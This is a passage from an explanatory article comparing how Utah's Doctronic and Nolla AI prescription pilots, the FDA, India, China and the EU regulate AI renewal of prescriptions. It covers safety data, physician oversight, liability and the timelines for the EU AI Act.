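The most specific account of safety is a status report, written about three months after launch, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its doctors and AI disagreed, and rated the risk to patients between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely.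 The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help at any hour and in several languages. An independent evaluation has since begun.

If none of the 250 patients in phase one suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 83. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases did, that limit would fall to about 1 in 400. Because a doctor checks every phase-one renewal before the patient gets the drug, a lack of injuries would show that the AI and the doctor are safe together. Assessing the AI's safety on its own requires counting the errors that doctors catch and any they miss.

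### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. They also argued that at each prescription renewal, a doctor should reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works, rather than treat the renewal as routine paperwork. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

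The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). State officials wrote that medical experts had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. They promised the board a larger role in later reviews. They could also change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

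This is a good answer for phase one but a weaker one for phases two and three, because those phases remove the check that the officials relied on when they called the programme safe.

National organizations sided with the board. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals often depend on whether the patient's condition has changed or a blood test is overdue. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News an example for *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. If a patient renewing a drug mentions a headache or a rash, somebody has to work out whether the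 drug caused it.

In its May memo, the office replied more fully, comparing Doctronic with the care patients actually get, which often falls short of the careful review the board described. Doctors in busy practices approve refills from a queue, sometimes without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. About 22 percent of adults in the state have no primary-care provider, and researchers have linked missed medication to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Refusing an AI renewal does not protect a patient who then stops taking enalapril because she cannot get an appointment.

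That is the best argument for the pilot, but the memo also acknowledges its limits. A pharmacist usually meets the patient and may know her history. Earlier test results are most useful in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, while an AI could renew a drug for 90 days at a time.

The office considered making Doctronic obtain every patient's health record. It decided instead to recommend that the company encourage patients to share the record or accept a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline. It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

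- Flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, would leave the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

The state's slides show that one drug was removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. Either way, these changes support the board's complaint about the process. Experts had reviewed the list before launch, but the office proposed the new safeguards only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised it. The office and the medical board have since formed a joint working group.

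### A doctor's liability and a 200-dollar cap

The agreement suspends professional discipline but does not affect a patient's right to sue. It also requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from the pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the standard of a physician.

Its terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month at the launch price would pay 24 dollars in six months, so her cap would be 200 dollars. An injured patient could have faced a long dispute over whether the cap was valid before anyone considered the AI's mistake.

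In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state's slides list changes to the terms that clarify liability. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, had criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

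In Utah, a patient can seek compensation from Doctronic, but no individual prescriber risks losing a licence merely for having their name on the AI's decision. The closest substitute for that discipline is the state's power to end the agreement, which would stop the whole service at once.

### A first prescription, for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Another, Expect Fitness, will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI may choose a drug the patient has never taken.

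Nolla's patients are adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. They photograph their faces and answer questions about their health, and the AI picks one of eight creams or gels. Doctors will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards. After that, they will check at least 10 percent each month. Every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it.

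This agreement sets passing scores, which Doctronic's does not. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with its reviewers before each new phase. It must also never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug at all. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short of the first test if the two companies measured agreement the same way. The second test allows no misses, but it is statistically weak. An AI that misses 3 percent of hard stops would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing if it were tested on 100 of them, and a higher chance in a sample of 100 patients, which would include far fewer hard stops.

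Nolla's narrow scope does more for safety than the thresholds do. An unsuitable acne cream will usually cause redness or peeling, which is much less harmful than what a wrong heart drug can cause. Nolla also met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### What Utah can tell a country with a ban

Utah has shown that a government can allow AI prescriptions within limits. It can specify which drugs AI may renew, require a label on each AI renewal, demand monthly data and keep doctors in place until the data justify removing them. Beijing's pilot of online first visits is similarly narrow, but doctors there still make every decision.

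China bans software from prescribing without a doctor. None of Doctronic's published results so far come from that situation, so they cannot show that the ban is unnecessary. If phase two begins, the state will start to learn how the AI performs when patients get the drug before a doctor reviews the prescription.

Some differences would remain even then. Doctronic charges for the renewal and sends it to a pharmacy the patient chooses, while several Chinese platforms make money from selling the drug. Good results in Utah would therefore be weak evidence that a seller's own AI would refuse a sale. Utah's patients also chose to use the service, and the office admits it doesn't know how they differ from patients who didn't. A system that works for people who can photograph a label and answer questions accurately may do worse with others.

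Bad results would likewise count only against one company's product and its list of drugs, and a narrower system might still be safe. Neither good nor bad results would settle whether a company can take over the responsibility that Chinese law places on doctors and hospitals.

### Is it a practitioner or a device?

American states license the people who practise medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. An AI that renews prescriptions does a practitioner's work but is also a product, so the states and the FDA could each reasonably claim authority over it or leave it to the other.

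In the United States, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a chatbot in May 2026, while Utah suspended the licensing rules that might have stopped Doctronic. The FDA has mostly stayed uninvolved. In January it declined to comment on Doctronic, saying the issue was outside its purview, and in July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has described such systems as "devices — maybe you could call them devices — that are purporting to practice medicine".

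In November, the law firm Holland & Knight stressed that Utah's waivers bind only state regulators, so federal law on prescriptions, controlled substances and devices still applies. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a prescription must come from a practitioner licensed by law, and suspending enforcement of a licensing rule does not give software a licence. The pilots therefore depend partly on federal regulators choosing not to enforce the law, and a future FDA could decide to enforce it.

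A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would close this gap by letting an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

Requiring both approvals makes sense because they test different things. Device review assesses whether a particular version of a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose. Licensing also covers conduct after approval, through complaints, investigations and the threat of removal. Utah's officials have asked the medical board to consider a combined model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency" before wider use. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework for AI, according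 to TechTarget.

### India requires the doctor to speak to the patient

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of March 2020 say that platforms based on AI or machine learning may not counsel patients or prescribe medicines. Software may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a case, but the doctor must deliver the prescription or advice to the patient directly.

India's ban on counselling by AI goes beyond the wording of China's 2022 rules. An Indian telemedicine platform could not let a chatbot advise the woman to stop her potassium supplement, even if it did not change her enalapril. The duty to communicate directly would also rule out Doctronic's first phase, in which a doctor may approve a renewal without contacting the patient. But India is more permissive than China on first visits, because a doctor may prescribe certain drugs after a first consultation by video.

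India's telemedicine guidelines are part of the country's 2002 professional conduct rules for doctors. The National Medical Commission issued replacement rules in August 2023 but suspended them the same month, which brought the older rules back into force. Doctors who break the guidelines face professional discipline. The regulator can also blacklist a platform, which bars doctors from using it for telemedicine.

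### The EU requires software that people can overrule

The European Union's AI Act regulates how the software is designed. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale, and the AI Act then classes it as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore, override or stop it. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which neither China's rules nor India's guidelines mention. Article 26 requires the hospital or company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

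These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, while the December 2027 date applies to a separate list of uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

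Article 14 does not require a doctor to make each decision, so a system that renewed prescriptions while a trained person watched and could intervene might satisfy it. But EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, and each country decides which professionals qualify. An EU country that wanted to copy Utah would have to change its prescribing law and find a compliant product, and pharmacies in other EU countries might not have to honour the prescriptions.

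A separate directive on defective products will make it easier to hold the maker responsible. It counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

### The same renewal under four systems

| | Who may decide | What AI may do | How oversight is shown | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
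| China | The consulting physician | Take a history, suggest, warn of errors | Doctor's signature, pharmacist's review, data sent to the province | Usually the hospital; the doctor faces discipline |
| Utah (Doctronic) | A doctor in phase one, the AI in later phases | Renew listed drugs at the same dose | Review of every case, later of a sample; monthly reports | Doctronic can be sued; named prescribers have a waiver from discipline |
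| India | A registered doctor | Support the doctor, but not counsel or prescribe | Direct communication between doctor and patient | The doctor; the platform risks blacklisting |
| European Union | A professional entitled to prescribe under national law | Support decisions within its approved purpose | Software that people can override; trained overseers | Doctors and hospitals under national law; the maker if the product is defective |
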